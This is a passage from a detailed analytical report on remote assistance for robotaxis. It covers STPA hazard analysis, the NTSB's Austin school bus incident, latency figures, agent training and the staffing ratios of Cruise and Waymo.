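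Leveson and Thomas apply the fourth type only to actions that have a duration. A click on "confirm" has none, but the permission it creates lasts until the car uses it or something cancels it. If the designers gave the agent a separate "withdraw" button, the analysis would list the same problem as a withdrawal that comes too late. A permission can also end too soon. If the agent withdraws it when the robotaxi is halfway through the maneuver, the car may stop in the open lane facing opposing traffic, which is H2 again.

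The second row belongs in the analysis even if a company argues that the ADS would refuse a dangerous instruction, because STPA is a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas warn against leaving out an unsafe action just because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work or may not suit the situation. Here, the ADS looks for obstacles, and a truck waiting 60 metres away isn't one yet. If the truck sets off a few seconds after the robotaxi does, they meet in the single lane. The ADS may still brake in time to prevent a collision, but the road is then blocked in both directions. The San Francisco red-light case, in which a car acted on a remote agent's wrong answer, also belongs in this row.

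The fourth step covers the causes of unsafe actions and also correct actions that have no effect. Suppose the agent rightly confirms the path, but the ADS rejects it because a cone has tipped over and is slightly inside the clearance that the ADS keeps from objects. If the agent's screen doesn't show the reason, the agent may keep confirming the same path while the queue grows.

Inventing such scenarios takes imagination, and two analysts may produce different ones. Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, proposes a more formal procedure in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025). He wants to help beginners who get stuck and give reviewers a way to find gaps in a set of scenarios.

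### The vehicle's decision to request help

The request goes up the map from the ADS to the agent. The ADS has no authority over the agent, so strictly speaking the request is feedback, not a control action, but it can still be missing, late or excessive. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing feedback with control actions rarely changes the results much, because a problem that the analyst misses as a late action will turn up in the next step as late feedback. For the same reason, the dispute over whether agents control the car or merely advise it matters less, since an analyst who drew the agent's answer as information should arrive at much the same scenarios.

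**Not requesting help.** The ADS interprets "wait" as "come" with high confidence and drives into the open lane (H1, H2). The constraint is that the ADS must stay put or request help whenever a person may be directing traffic and it cannot interpret the signal reliably. In one causal scenario, the ADS's training data contained few workers who signal without a sign or paddle, so it mistakes an unfamiliar gesture for a familiar one. Koopman considers such overconfidence the main weakness of machine learning, and writes that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not recognize that it should call a person. The agent can't correct this error because the ADS never sends a request.

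**Requesting help too late.** The ADS sends its request when the front of the car is already in the open lane (H2, H3), rather than while the car still has somewhere to wait without obstructing anyone. The delay could come from a rule that seems reasonable, such as requesting help only after the ADS has tried and failed to classify the gesture. If the camera cannot resolve the worker's arm until the car is close, the attempt begins too late.

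Koopman estimates that ten seconds might be enough for someone to take over driving on an empty highway, but that a person may need 45 seconds or a minute when the scene is confused. Even at 10 mph, a car covers about 200 metres in 45 seconds, so a moving car might have to request help that far ahead. He concludes that a person who steps in only occasionally may not be able to help reliably until the car has made itself stable. The robotaxi in the invented case does this by stopping before the cones.

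**Requesting help too often.** The ADS sends a request at every roadworks, even where the worker is idle, and agents start to confirm by habit (H1, H2). The constraint is that requests must not become so frequent or predictable that agents stop examining each scene, and the company must check that they still do. Similarly, *Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) notes that the calibration of alarms affects how much remote operators trust the system.

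Some invented figures show how the habit could develop. Suppose the ADS sends an agent 20 requests per shift, and the right answer to two of them is "no". In a third dangerous case, the ADS proceeds without sending a request. Engineers then raise the confidence the ADS needs to proceed alone. It now sends 200 requests per shift, including one for the third case. An agent who confirmed every request without looking would have been right 90% of the time before the change and 98.5% of the time after it, so experience gives the agent little reason to look closely.

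Whether the change improves safety depends on how attentive agents remain as requests increase. If agents caught 95% of the dangerous cases sent to them at the lower rate, they stopped an average of 1.9 of the three that occurred per shift. At the higher rate, they must catch more than 63% of the three to improve on that. If they grow so used to requests that they catch less than 63%, the additional requests have made the service more dangerous.

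Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce requests, since each one takes up an agent's time and may delay a passenger. Koopman warns that counting requests works against safety if there is pressure to minimise the number. In the invented case, engineers could reduce requests either by improving how the ADS interprets hand signals or by lowering the confidence it needs before it drives on. The first change makes the car safer, but the second makes it more likely to drive into the open lane at the wrong time.

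The risk of habit makes this harder to manage, because a manager who wants fewer requests for financial reasons can honestly argue that agents have too many to examine properly. To judge a reduction, the company would also have to count the times a car should have requested help and didn't. These are hard to find because most end without incident, so reviewers would have to search recordings of trips where nothing seemed to go wrong.

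### Published analyses of remote driving

A 2021 STPA covered remote driving, in which an operator with a steering wheel and pedals drives a road vehicle over a mobile network and sees the road only through the vehicle's cameras. The analysis listed 17 unsafe control actions for the brake command alone. One was failing to brake for an object ahead. The 27 possible causes it listed for this failure included dirt on the lens, image compression that makes the object hard to see, and an operator with too little practice to react quickly.

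The analysis covered only steering, accelerating and braking. The operator received camera images, the speed and the steering angle, but no sound. The analysis treated the vehicle as a single block without internal controllers, and reduced traffic to a few conditions, such as whether another road user was in front, behind or in the next lane. Because of these simplifications, the results apply to almost any vehicle that a person drives remotely. They apply less well to the roadworks case, because the analysed vehicle had no ADS that could request help or reject an answer. The causes related to cameras and data links still apply, because a remote agent depends on the same kind of images.

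*Hazard Analysis of Action Loops for Automated Vehicle Remote Operation* (2021) applies STPA to a remote operator who acts as a fallback controller. The role includes intermittent control of the vehicle, which is closer to driving than to giving advice. The paper also considers that several operators may manage several vehicles, so an analyst has to consider who is responsible for which car.

### Published analyses of remote assistance

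Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems*, studied remote assistance and explicitly excluded remote driving. The University of California team modelled a generic taxi fleet of 100 to 300 vehicles with an operations centre and a maintenance centre. They combined STPA with three other methods:

- Event sequence diagrams start from one event, such as a car setting off to collect a passenger, and branch at each point where something succeeds or fails.
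- Concurrent task analysis breaks a goal down into the tasks that people and machines must each complete, in sequence or in parallel.
- Fault trees start from a bad outcome and work back to the combinations of basic events that could produce it.

The STPA part contained 38 control actions and 35 kinds of feedback. Altogether, the team found 43 high-level hazards with 912 associated failure modes, and selected 20 hazard scenarios that highlight remote operations. In 14 of these, the operations centre fails at a task such as detecting that a car needs to stop, sending it the correct command, or contacting first responders. The vehicle is at fault in five and the maintenance centre in one.

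The team rated each scenario from 1 to 5 based on its relative frequency, controllability and potential severity. Ten of the 20 reached level 5. The team selected the scenarios and deliberately preferred to overestimate the risk, so this result does not mean that half of the ways remote assistance can go wrong are likely to kill someone. The ratings are more useful for deciding what to fix first. The priorities for fleet operators include training, working conditions, and rules on connectivity and dispatch. The team also suggests that an operator set narrower limits than the developer's on where its cars may drive, so that they stay within reliable wireless coverage.

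Correa-Jullian and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the California study, also consider remote assistance, but they start from human reliability analysis rather than STPA. This method is used in nuclear power and other industries to study how conditions such as fatigue, time pressure and poor procedures affect human error. They treat the operator and the ADS as a team and look for equivalent influences on the ADS. A person's alertness corresponds roughly to the state of the car's sensors and computers, and a person's tolerance of risk to the confidence threshold at which the ADS triggers a fallback. In the roadworks case, STPA identifies the late confirmation as a hazard, and these influences help explain when it becomes more likely, for instance when an agent has just switched from another car or has a delayed picture.

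Pimentel and Guska's 2026 workshop model excludes remote drivers and gives remote operators a supporting role. One map shows one car and one operator, and another shows many cars and operators sharing a wireless network. A fleet operator directs the remote operators in both. The model treats what operators see through the cars' cameras as a separate feedback channel from electronic data. It also extends STPA from safety to congestion by adding "inadequate control actions", such as wrong advice about where other vehicles are at a junction. Pimentel and Guska list power cuts, wireless failures and overloaded operators among the causes of loss.

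Their slides give no data on how often any of these results occurs. One of the two unsafe control actions they list is "timid driving behavior", with no context. Leveson and Thomas require a context, which matters here because timid driving would be sensible beside a road crew but a problem in front of an ambulance.

### Strengths and limits of the method

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) credits STPA with finding unsafe interactions between working components, and the last row of the roadworks table is an example. The agent and the ADS both acted correctly when the agent confirmed and the ADS waited for the pedestrian. The danger arose because the permission was still in force after the situation it was meant for had passed. An analyst who listed only parts that might fail, such as the camera, the data link and the brakes, would have had no reason to include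 that row.

Older methods can catch some of these problems. The fault trees in the California study include human errors, such as an operator who fails to assess the state of the vehicle, and a careful analyst could add "operator confirms too late". STPA's advantage is that its four types prompt the analyst to consider a late answer for every action on the map, even if no one has thought of it as a failure.

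A more serious limitation is that STPA does not produce probabilities. The table doesn't show whether an agent will misread a worker once in a hundred requests or once in a million, so a company that can afford either better cameras or more agents can't use the table to choose between them.

Ma and colleagues answer this by combining methods. In their account, event sequence diagrams can quantify how often events occur, fault trees can quantify the probability of failure, and STPA extends the analysis to events in which nothing fails. For example, suppose the fleet sends 1,000 requests a month at roadworks like the invented one, and the worker is holding the robotaxi in 300 of them. If agents wrongly confirm in 1% of those, three cars a month get a wrong answer. If the ADS fails to stop for opposing traffic in 5% of such cases, the expected number of dangerous encounters is 0.15 a month,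 or about one every seven months.

That event-sequence calculation treats the agent's mistake and the ADS's failure to stop as independent. The STPA control structure gives a reason to doubt this, because it shows that the agent and the ADS rely on the same cameras. If dust from the roadworks caused the agent's mistake, it may also hide the oncoming truck from the ADS. If the ADS then fails to stop in half of these cases instead of 5%, the expected number rises tenfold, to 1.5 a month.

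Leveson and Thomas's objection to assigning failure probabilities to software and people is persuasive for rare situations and for software that changes every few weeks. It is less persuasive for common requests, because agents answer many of them and companies record the sessions, so reviewers could count the errors. Correa-Jullian and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations have collected data on remote supervision, which makes models of it hard to validate. Ma and colleagues used a scale of relative frequency for their scenarios instead of calculating probabilities. For now, the combined approach is better at ranking hazards than at predicting how many crashes they will cause.

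The results also depend on which service is mapped. In the California model, operators watch the fleet continuously as a backup for when a car fails to detect a problem, so several of the highest-rated scenarios involve an operator who doesn't notice something. Waymo says its agents only answer requests. On a map of its service, nobody at the operations centre would have the job of noticing, and the same hazard would appear as a car that failed to request help. Training operators to be more vigilant would therefore reduce the risk in the California model but do little in Waymo's service.

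Leveson and Thomas claim that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but even if they are, they cover only the actions that the analyst has put on the map. Pimentel and Guska's list of people and systems at a city junction includes the power grid, pedestrians and emergency responders, but no road crew. That is reasonable for a study prompted by a power cut, but an analyst who reused their map for the roadworks case would leave out the road worker, whose signal could change while the agent was still deciding.

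## What the remote agent sees, knows and gets wrong

A remote agent starts each request knowing almost nothing about the trip. A driver approaching the roadworks in the example above would have seen the worker, the cones and the queue well before having to decide anything. Waymo's software sends each request to any available agent certified for that type of question, so the agent may have been helping a car in another city a few seconds earlier. On average, the car gets its answer within "a matter of seconds", including transmission time both ways.

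### Seconds to understand a scene

The information available to a remote agent depends on the company. Zoox's tacticians can see and hear what the ADS detects, and can also see its planned next actions. Motional's agents get the exterior cameras and sensors but no cabin camera or cabin audio, so a passenger who spots a hazard can't alert them by pointing or shouting. Tesla's agents watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car until the software assigns it to them, so they can't look in early on a car that seems to be getting into difficulty.

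Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for noticing what is in a scene, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In STPA terms, it is the content of the agent's process model. An agent can answer a question in a few seconds because they only have to examine the part of the scene that the question is about. Taking over the driving requires knowing about everything that could matter in the next moments, which helps explain Koopman's estimate that it can take up to a minute in a confused scene.

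A narrow question therefore lets the agent answer faster, but whoever wrote the question has largely decided where the agent will look. An agent asked about a traffic light may never notice a child on the far kerb.

Correa-Jullian and colleagues adapt a model of control-room crews that divides an operator's work into taking in information, deciding and acting. A remote operator gets all of this information through an interface. Delay, poor interface design, communication problems and the operator's sense of urgency and responsibility for the decision all add to the load. The paper cites research on human teams in which poor communication and coordination contributed more to accidents than gaps in technical knowledge did. It adds that a team can catch its own errors only if its members share an understanding of how the system is performing and check one another's work. There is little opportunity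 for either when the car sends one question and the operator replies with one word. The framework doesn't measure how often remote agents misread a scene or how much any one influence matters.

Aviation has longer experience of supporting vehicles remotely. In Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former Navy fighter pilot, compares the two technologies and warns that communication delays or a stressed remote operator could put lives at risk. The article suggests that robotaxi companies study the early mistakes made with combat drones. The comparison fits some remote jobs better than others. A Tesla agent who takes direct control of a car faces the same delay problem as a drone pilot, and a member of Waymo's event response team who deals with a crash may well be under stress, but an agent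 who says whether a parked car's cabin is clean has neither problem.

Markey had likened remote agents to aircraft dispatchers. In Waymo's letter, Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, rejects the comparison because dispatchers actively monitor a flight for its whole duration, which Waymo's agents do not do for a trip. He offers this as evidence that the agents play a smaller part. It also puts them at a disadvantage when a problem arises, because they have to learn about the car from the request, whereas a dispatcher already knows the flight.

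### A wrong answer in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents for the US federal government and recommends safety measures. Its preliminary report from March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how one remote agent's answer led an automated vehicle to pass a school bus while students were boarding.

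At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side. The street has two through lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic, with no divider. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and to remain stopped. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

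An empty Waymo was coming the other way in the left eastbound through lane and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. Once it had stopped, the Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

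This was one of a series. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* counted at least two dozen such violations in Austin when the investigation began in January. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, responded that none had involved a collision, that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, and that they do better around school buses than human drivers. He also cited the Austin school district's report of more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. The other five vehicles on East Oltorf Street presumably had human drivers. But a safety comparison requires the rate of violations per encounter, and human drivers in Austin meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars do.

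Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that a Waymo passed another Austin bus on 25 March while children were boarding. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of the company's vehicles in November.

### How the error got through

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It has reported that the car stopped and sent a question, the agent gave a wrong answer, and the car drove on. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which analyses the companies' replies to the senator, says the NTSB found that the car relied on the agent's incorrect information. Koopman writes that the agent's mistake contributed to the incident. Both claims are reasonable inferences from the sequence of events, but the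 NTSB has not said whether the car would have stayed where it was without the answer. It might have driven on anyway. Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier because, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again too early.

The car's sensors had detected enough for it to stop, and the wording of the question shows that the software had at least identified an active school bus as a possibility. Nobody outside the investigation knows how likely the software rated that possibility. The request doesn't prove that the uncertainty was serious, because Waymo says its cars sometimes send one as an extra check.

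The NTSB does not describe the agent's screen, so every explanation of the "No" is a guess. The turn lane and a westbound lane lay between the Waymo and the bus, and cars in the westbound lane may have briefly hidden the bus's lights or a stop arm. If the agent had a still image, it could have been taken between flashes of the lights. Four cars had also driven past the bus by the time the agent answered, and an agent who joined the scene late and saw traffic moving freely might have assumed that nothing required it to stop.

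The question itself is another possible cause of the error, because it combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, that it is a school bus with its signals off, or that the agent can't make out any signals, and the car receives the same answer in each case. Separate questions about the type of vehicle, the lights and the stop arms would show which part the agent disputes, and a "cannot tell" button would let agents report doubt instead of answering "No". The question also reads like a request to label a picture and doesn't indicate that "No" can release a car to drive past children.

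**What the car did with the answer.** Waymo designed the ADS to keep checking advice against a changing scene, but on East Oltorf Street the signals had not changed. The stop arms were out before the agent answered and were still out when the car passed them. The safeguard proposed for the roadworks, which discards an answer if the worker's signal has changed since the agent judged it, would not have prevented the error. A check for obstacles would not have prevented it either if the lane ahead was empty. The ADS needed to compare "No" with its own evidence of flashing lights or a stop arm and stay put if they conflicted. Investigators have yet to say whether the car lacked such a check or had one that failed.

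Nobody else could have intervened. The car had no passenger to object or press the help button, and the NTSB mentions no second agent.

### How sure the car should be before it moves

A wrong "No", which sends a car past children who may be about to cross, is far worse than a wrong "Yes", which holds up an empty car until the bus leaves. If *C* is the ratio of the harm from wrongly passing to the harm from wrongly waiting, and *p* is the probability that the signals are active, passing is the better choice only when *p* × *C* is smaller than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is below 1/(1 + *C*).

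Suppose that wrongly passing is a thousand times worse than wrongly waiting. The car should then go only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 0.1%. The agent from the traffic-light example is right 99 times in 100. If the car's own estimate was a 50% chance that the signals were active, a "No" from this agent lowers it to 1%, which is ten times the limit. If the car's estimate was 90%, a "No" lowers it to about 8%. On these invented figures, one answer from a good agent is not enough to release a car that had real grounds to stop.

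A second agent who also answered "No" would bring the chance down to about 0.01% in the equal case, if the two agents' errors were independent. The errors would not be independent if both agents looked at the same picture with a car in front of the stop arm. Waiting is often better, because school buses don't stay at a stop for long. After a few seconds, either the robotaxi has a new view or the bus has gone.

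### The red light in San Francisco

In January 2024, a Waymo in San Francisco entered a junction on a red light after what Koopman describes as a remote agent's incorrect command. The record of the case describes the car's movements more fully than the agent's part. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) reproduces the report Waymo filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes.

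At 10:52 a.m. the car was waiting at a junction, facing north. It started forward while the light was red. As it entered the junction, it detected a moped travelling east and braked. The rider then braked, fell on the wet road, and slid to a stop in front of the stationary car. Neither the moped nor the rider touched the car, and Waymo reported no injuries.

Waymo's San Francisco crash report does not explain why the car set off. It does not mention a remote agent, and the field for the type of driver or operator contains "None". The link between the agent and the red light comes from later accounts of the incident. Someone who read only the crash report would conclude that no person had been involved in the car's decision. This matters for Zoox's reply to Markey, which referred him to public crash reports for any part its tacticians had played in a crash.

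If the later accounts are right, the same kind of error occurred in San Francisco and Austin. A person misjudged a signal that required a stationary car to wait, and the car set off. Neither error involved an obstacle in the car's path, which is what the car is best able to check for itself.

After the error in San Francisco, the ADS detected a moped and braked in time to avoid a collision, but too late to prevent the rider from falling. In Austin, no one stepped out, so the ADS had nothing to brake for and the car completed the illegal manoeuvre. If a child had come round the front of the bus, with every reason to expect traffic to be stationary, avoiding a collision would have depended on emergency braking, as it did in San Francisco.

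Outsiders helped reveal both cases. Waymo filed the San Francisco report because a passenger in its car said the moped might have been damaged. In Austin, the bus carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. A wrong answer at a quiet junction, with no passenger on board and no outside camera nearby, would be recorded only in the company's own logs. Two cases in two years are therefore very weak evidence of how often agents get such questions wrong.

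### Delay on the link and time to an answer

After the Austin incident, Senator Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. In the companies' replies, "latency" mostly means the time a message takes to travel between the car and the agent. The total time to get an answer also includes the wait for a free agent and the time the agent takes to look, think and respond.

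The table gives one-way transmission delays from the companies' letters and from their later correspondence with the senator's staff.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms from agent to car | Not stated |
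| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not stated | Not stated |

Markey's office points out that Waymo's delay from abroad is two-thirds higher than its delay within the United States, and argues that this undermines the company's claim that physical distance matters little. Waymo's claim was that distance across the network matters more than distance on the ground, and it notes that its two US centres have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. An agent abroad still gets an older picture, but it is more useful to ask whether an extra tenth of a second in each direction changes the agent's answer.

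When the car receives the answer, the agent's information is as old as three periods added together: the time the picture takes to reach the agent, the time between the agent's last look and the click, and the time the answer takes to travel back. If the agent last looks at the kerb two seconds before clicking, Waymo's median delays in both directions make the information 2.3 seconds old for an agent in the United States and 2.5 seconds old for one abroad. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in the first case and 3.5 metres in the second. The pedestrian covers most of that distance in the two seconds before the click, and using an agent abroad adds about 30 centimetres.

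The senator's report cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That figure applies to a person who steers, as Tesla's agents sometimes can. The report acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Its criticism of the gaps in the companies' figures is stronger. A median shows only that half of all messages arrive faster, but the slowest messages are the ones that matter for safety. A picture that freezes for five seconds while a light changes could mislead any agent, and a fleet could have many such freezes without changing its median. Waymo tells agents to escalate a request if the delay becomes significant, but that works only if the agent can tell that the picture is old.

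None of this explains the Austin answer. The agent was at a US centre, where the median delay is 150 milliseconds. More importantly, the bus's stop arms were already out when the agent answered and stayed out until the car had passed, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown the bus with its signals active. Delay could have caused the error only if the picture dated from before the bus activated its signals. A weak connection might also have blurred the image, but that could happen however far the agent was from the car.

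### Licences and location

About half of Waymo's agents work in two cities in the Philippines, and the others work in Arizona and Michigan. Of the seven companies that Markey questioned, only Waymo uses agents abroad. The agents in the Philippines must hold a driving licence that the Philippine authorities recognise, but they don't need a US one. Markey's office objects that a foreign driving test is no substitute for a US one, because the rules of the road differ. It also asks whether the agent in the Austin case had a US licence.

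The NTSB does not say. But Markey's worry about licensing concerns agents in the Philippines, and this agent was in Novi, a suburb of Detroit, so overseas staffing did not cause this error and the lack of a US licence is an unlikely explanation. The case doesn't show that location is irrelevant in general. To test that, Waymo would have to compare how often agents at each centre get the same type of question wrong, and it has published no such figures.

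A licence also probably wouldn't help much with this question. The agent only had to recognise flashing lights and a stop arm, which a person can do without ever having driven. Applying the Texas rule on school buses was the car's job. Knowing the rules matters more when an agent chooses a path or approves a plan, since a path can be free of obstacles and still illegal. Even then, a US licence is a crude test, because traffic law varies by state and an agent who passed a driving test in Michigan has not been examined on Texas law.

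Motional's agents hold US licences, except for a few who cannot get one because of a physical disability. These agents may know the rules and read a scene as well as any colleague, so Motional's practice separates knowledge from the ability to drive. Aurora says it requires licences so that it can check applicants' driving records and exclude people with serious offences. A licence used this way is evidence of character and past conduct, and a Philippine driving record, which Waymo also checks, could serve the same purpose.

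### Training and the working day

An agent's training is probably a better guide to what the agent knows. Waymo's agents must pass a certification test for each type of request before they answer live ones, and they must recertify every six months. They attend lectures on how the ADS works, shadow experienced agents, practise on recordings of real events, and use the live tools under supervision. Waymo says it trains its agents in the Philippines on local road rules and requires upper-intermediate English (level B2 on the European scale). Vendor companies oversee these agents, with direct supervision by Waymo. Waymo also tests its agents' spatial recognition, which they need to combine several camera views into one scene.

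Other companies put more emphasis on experience with the vehicle. Motional's programme takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. May Mobility's trainees work with live vehicles on private roads and then, under supervision, on public ones. Tesla trains its agents behind the wheel and prefers people who have worked in ride-hailing. Someone who has sat in the car may be better at judging the distance to a bus that looks small on a screen. None of the companies gives error rates before and after training, so there is no way to tell which programme works best.

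How much trained agents remember also depends on how often a situation comes up. An agent who learned the school bus question in a classroom and sees it live twice a month may be less reliable than one who sees it every morning. Zoox retrains its tacticians when their tools change or the service area grows, which addresses changes the company knows about. Companies could also mix recorded scenes with known answers into the live queue. This would keep agents familiar with rare questions and let the company measure errors, although showing that an error rate is low takes many answers. If reviewers check 3,000 answers to one type of question and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

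The companies describe fatigue in similar terms, but their working hours vary. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. May Mobility's shifts last 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's agents spend about seven and a half hours in their seats. Waymo gives examples of nine-hour shifts, including one from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., and lets tired agents log out at any time. The system then passes their work to others. Logging out depends on agents noticing that they are tired and deciding to stop, and fatigue makes both harder.

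Companies also shape agents' behaviour by what they measure. Waymo scores agents on correctness and handling time. Motional looks at whether an interaction was completed successfully and how long it took to connect and resolve. Speed is easy to record for every request, but someone has to review a session to judge whether the answer was right, and Waymo's team leads do this for a sample. An agent who spends ten more seconds checking a stop arm will look slower on every request, but will look more accurate only if a reviewer happens to pick a session where the extra care made a difference.

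The companies also respond differently to a wrong answer. Waymo requires remedial training before a decertified agent can return to live requests. May Mobility builds a simulation of the event for training, counsels the agent individually, and dismisses the agent if the problem persists or is severe enough. Aurora investigates what caused the error and may change its tools or procedures. Removing an agent who has just made a serious mistake is a sensible precaution, but if a blocked view or a two-part question misled the agent in Novi, retraining that person would leave the next agent with the same problem.

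## What the staffing ratios of Cruise and Waymo do and do not show

Even a well-trained agent can't help a car promptly if every agent is busy when the request arrives. How often that happens depends on how many agents are on duty, how many requests the cars send and how long each request takes. Cruise and Waymo have each disclosed enough to calculate a staffing ratio, the number of vehicles per remote agent on duty. Waymo's is higher, and some commentators treat it as proof that its cars seldom need help.

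### The disclosures

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, gave its figures in November 2023, just after it had grounded its driverless cars following a collision that injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. The New York Times had reported that Cruise workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that this was how often cars opened a remote assistance session, and that sessions took up 2–4% of driverless time. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reproduces a CNBC report that attributes the rest of the figures to a company spokesperson. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* names the spokesperson as Tiffany Testo.

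Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote in a company blog post on 17 February 2026 that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles.

| | Cruise, November 2023 | Waymo, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per agent on duty | 15–20 | About 43 |
| Vehicles in the count | Driverless cars on the road | The whole fleet |
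| Agents in the count | Remote assistance agents | Remote assistance agents, including the event response team |
| Distance between requests | 4–5 miles | Not disclosed |
| Share of driving time in a session | 2–4% | Not disclosed |
| Speed of response | Over 98% of sessions answered within 3 seconds | "A matter of seconds" on average from request to advice |

Waymo's fleet has grown since then. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) put it at about 4,000 vehicles in September, with more than 500,000 paid trips a week. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a November recall of all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. The February count of agents appears to be the latest public one. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty in November, the ratio would have been 1 agent to 64 vehicles, and Waymo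 would have needed about 105 agents to keep it at 1 to 43.

Infobae also reports two million driverless miles a week, half of what Waymo reported in February for a smaller fleet. The same article says the company's safety data had grown by 50 million miles since its previous report. If those reports were three months apart, the cars drove nearly four million miles a week, so the two million figure is probably a mistake.

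### Why the ratios are not like for like

According to the published figures, each Waymo agent supports more than twice as many cars as a Cruise agent did, but the two companies counted cars differently. Cruise counted only the driverless cars on the road, while Waymo counted every car it had, including those parked at a depot for charging or repair, which send few requests, if any.

As Herger (2026) points out in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Waymo doesn't publish the number of vehicles in service, but its mileage allows a rough estimate. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour, averaged over day and night. If the cars average 10 mph including stops, about 2,380 of them are on the road at once, or 34 per agent. The number per agent falls to 23 at 15 mph and to 17 at 20 mph, which is inside Cruise's range. These speeds are guesses, but the estimates show that much of the gap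 between the two companies could come from how they count vehicles. The ratio also changes during the day. More cars are out on a Friday evening than at four in the morning, and Waymo does not say whether it puts more agents on duty to match.

The two companies may also count different kinds of agents. Waymo's 70 include the event response team, and a member who spends half an hour on a crash can't answer requests from other cars during that time. If ten of the 70 were doing such work, the ratio for ordinary requests would be 1 to 50. Cruise did not say whether its agents had similar duties.

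The New York Times also reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, which is compatible with one remote agent for every 15 to 20 vehicles. Vogt said the 1.5 probably included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars. It also counts all employees, most of whom are off duty at any moment. Keeping one position staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. One agent on duty for every 15 to 20 cars therefore requires 0.21 to 0.28 employees per car, well below the total of 1.5. By the same arithmetic, Waymo needs about 290 people to keep 70 on duty. The number of employees per car helps to show what a service costs to run, but is little help in estimating how long a car waits for an answer.

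### How busy the agents are

Cruise's figures allow a rough estimate of its agents' workload. If an agent supports 15 cars and each car is in a session 2% of the time, the agent has 15 × 0.02 = 0.3 sessions in progress on average, and is busy 30% of the time, with plenty of capacity to spare. With 20 cars, each in a session 4% of the time, the average is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 sessions, so the agent is busy 80% of the time and has much less spare capacity.

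Both results assume that each session occupies one agent from start to finish. Vogt said that cars often opened a session before it was certain they would need help, and that they resolved many of these before anyone looked. Agents were therefore probably less busy than calculated.

The same figures imply an average session of 29 to 72 seconds at 10 mph, since a car takes 24 to 30 minutes to cover four to five miles at that speed and receives assistance for 2–4% of that time. At 15 mph, the average is 19 to 48 seconds. Both ranges are consistent with Vogt's description of many quick confirmations and some longer sessions in which an agent guided the car through a difficult spot.

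For Waymo, the calculation has to start from mileage. Seventy agents on duty for 168 hours provide 11,760 agent-hours a week. Dividing four million miles by this gives about 340 miles per agent-hour. If Waymo's cars sent requests as often as Cruise's did in 2023, about once every 4.5 miles, each agent would receive about 76 an hour, or one every 48 seconds. An agent who spent 30 seconds on each would be busy 63% of the time. Seventy agents could therefore have handled requests at that rate, provided that they answered them quickly.

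Waymo keeps its actual request rate confidential. In its letter to Markey, the company says only that requests per mile have fallen materially over time and that the ADS resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. If so, agents have less to do than the 48-second calculation implies. But the share that the ADS resolves first also depends on how quickly agents answer. Suppose a van blocks the lane for 20 seconds. If an agent replies after 10 seconds, the agent resolves the request. If all the agents are busy for 30 seconds, the van has moved by then and the car has resolved the request alone. A company with too few agents could therefore report a higher share of requests resolved by its cars.

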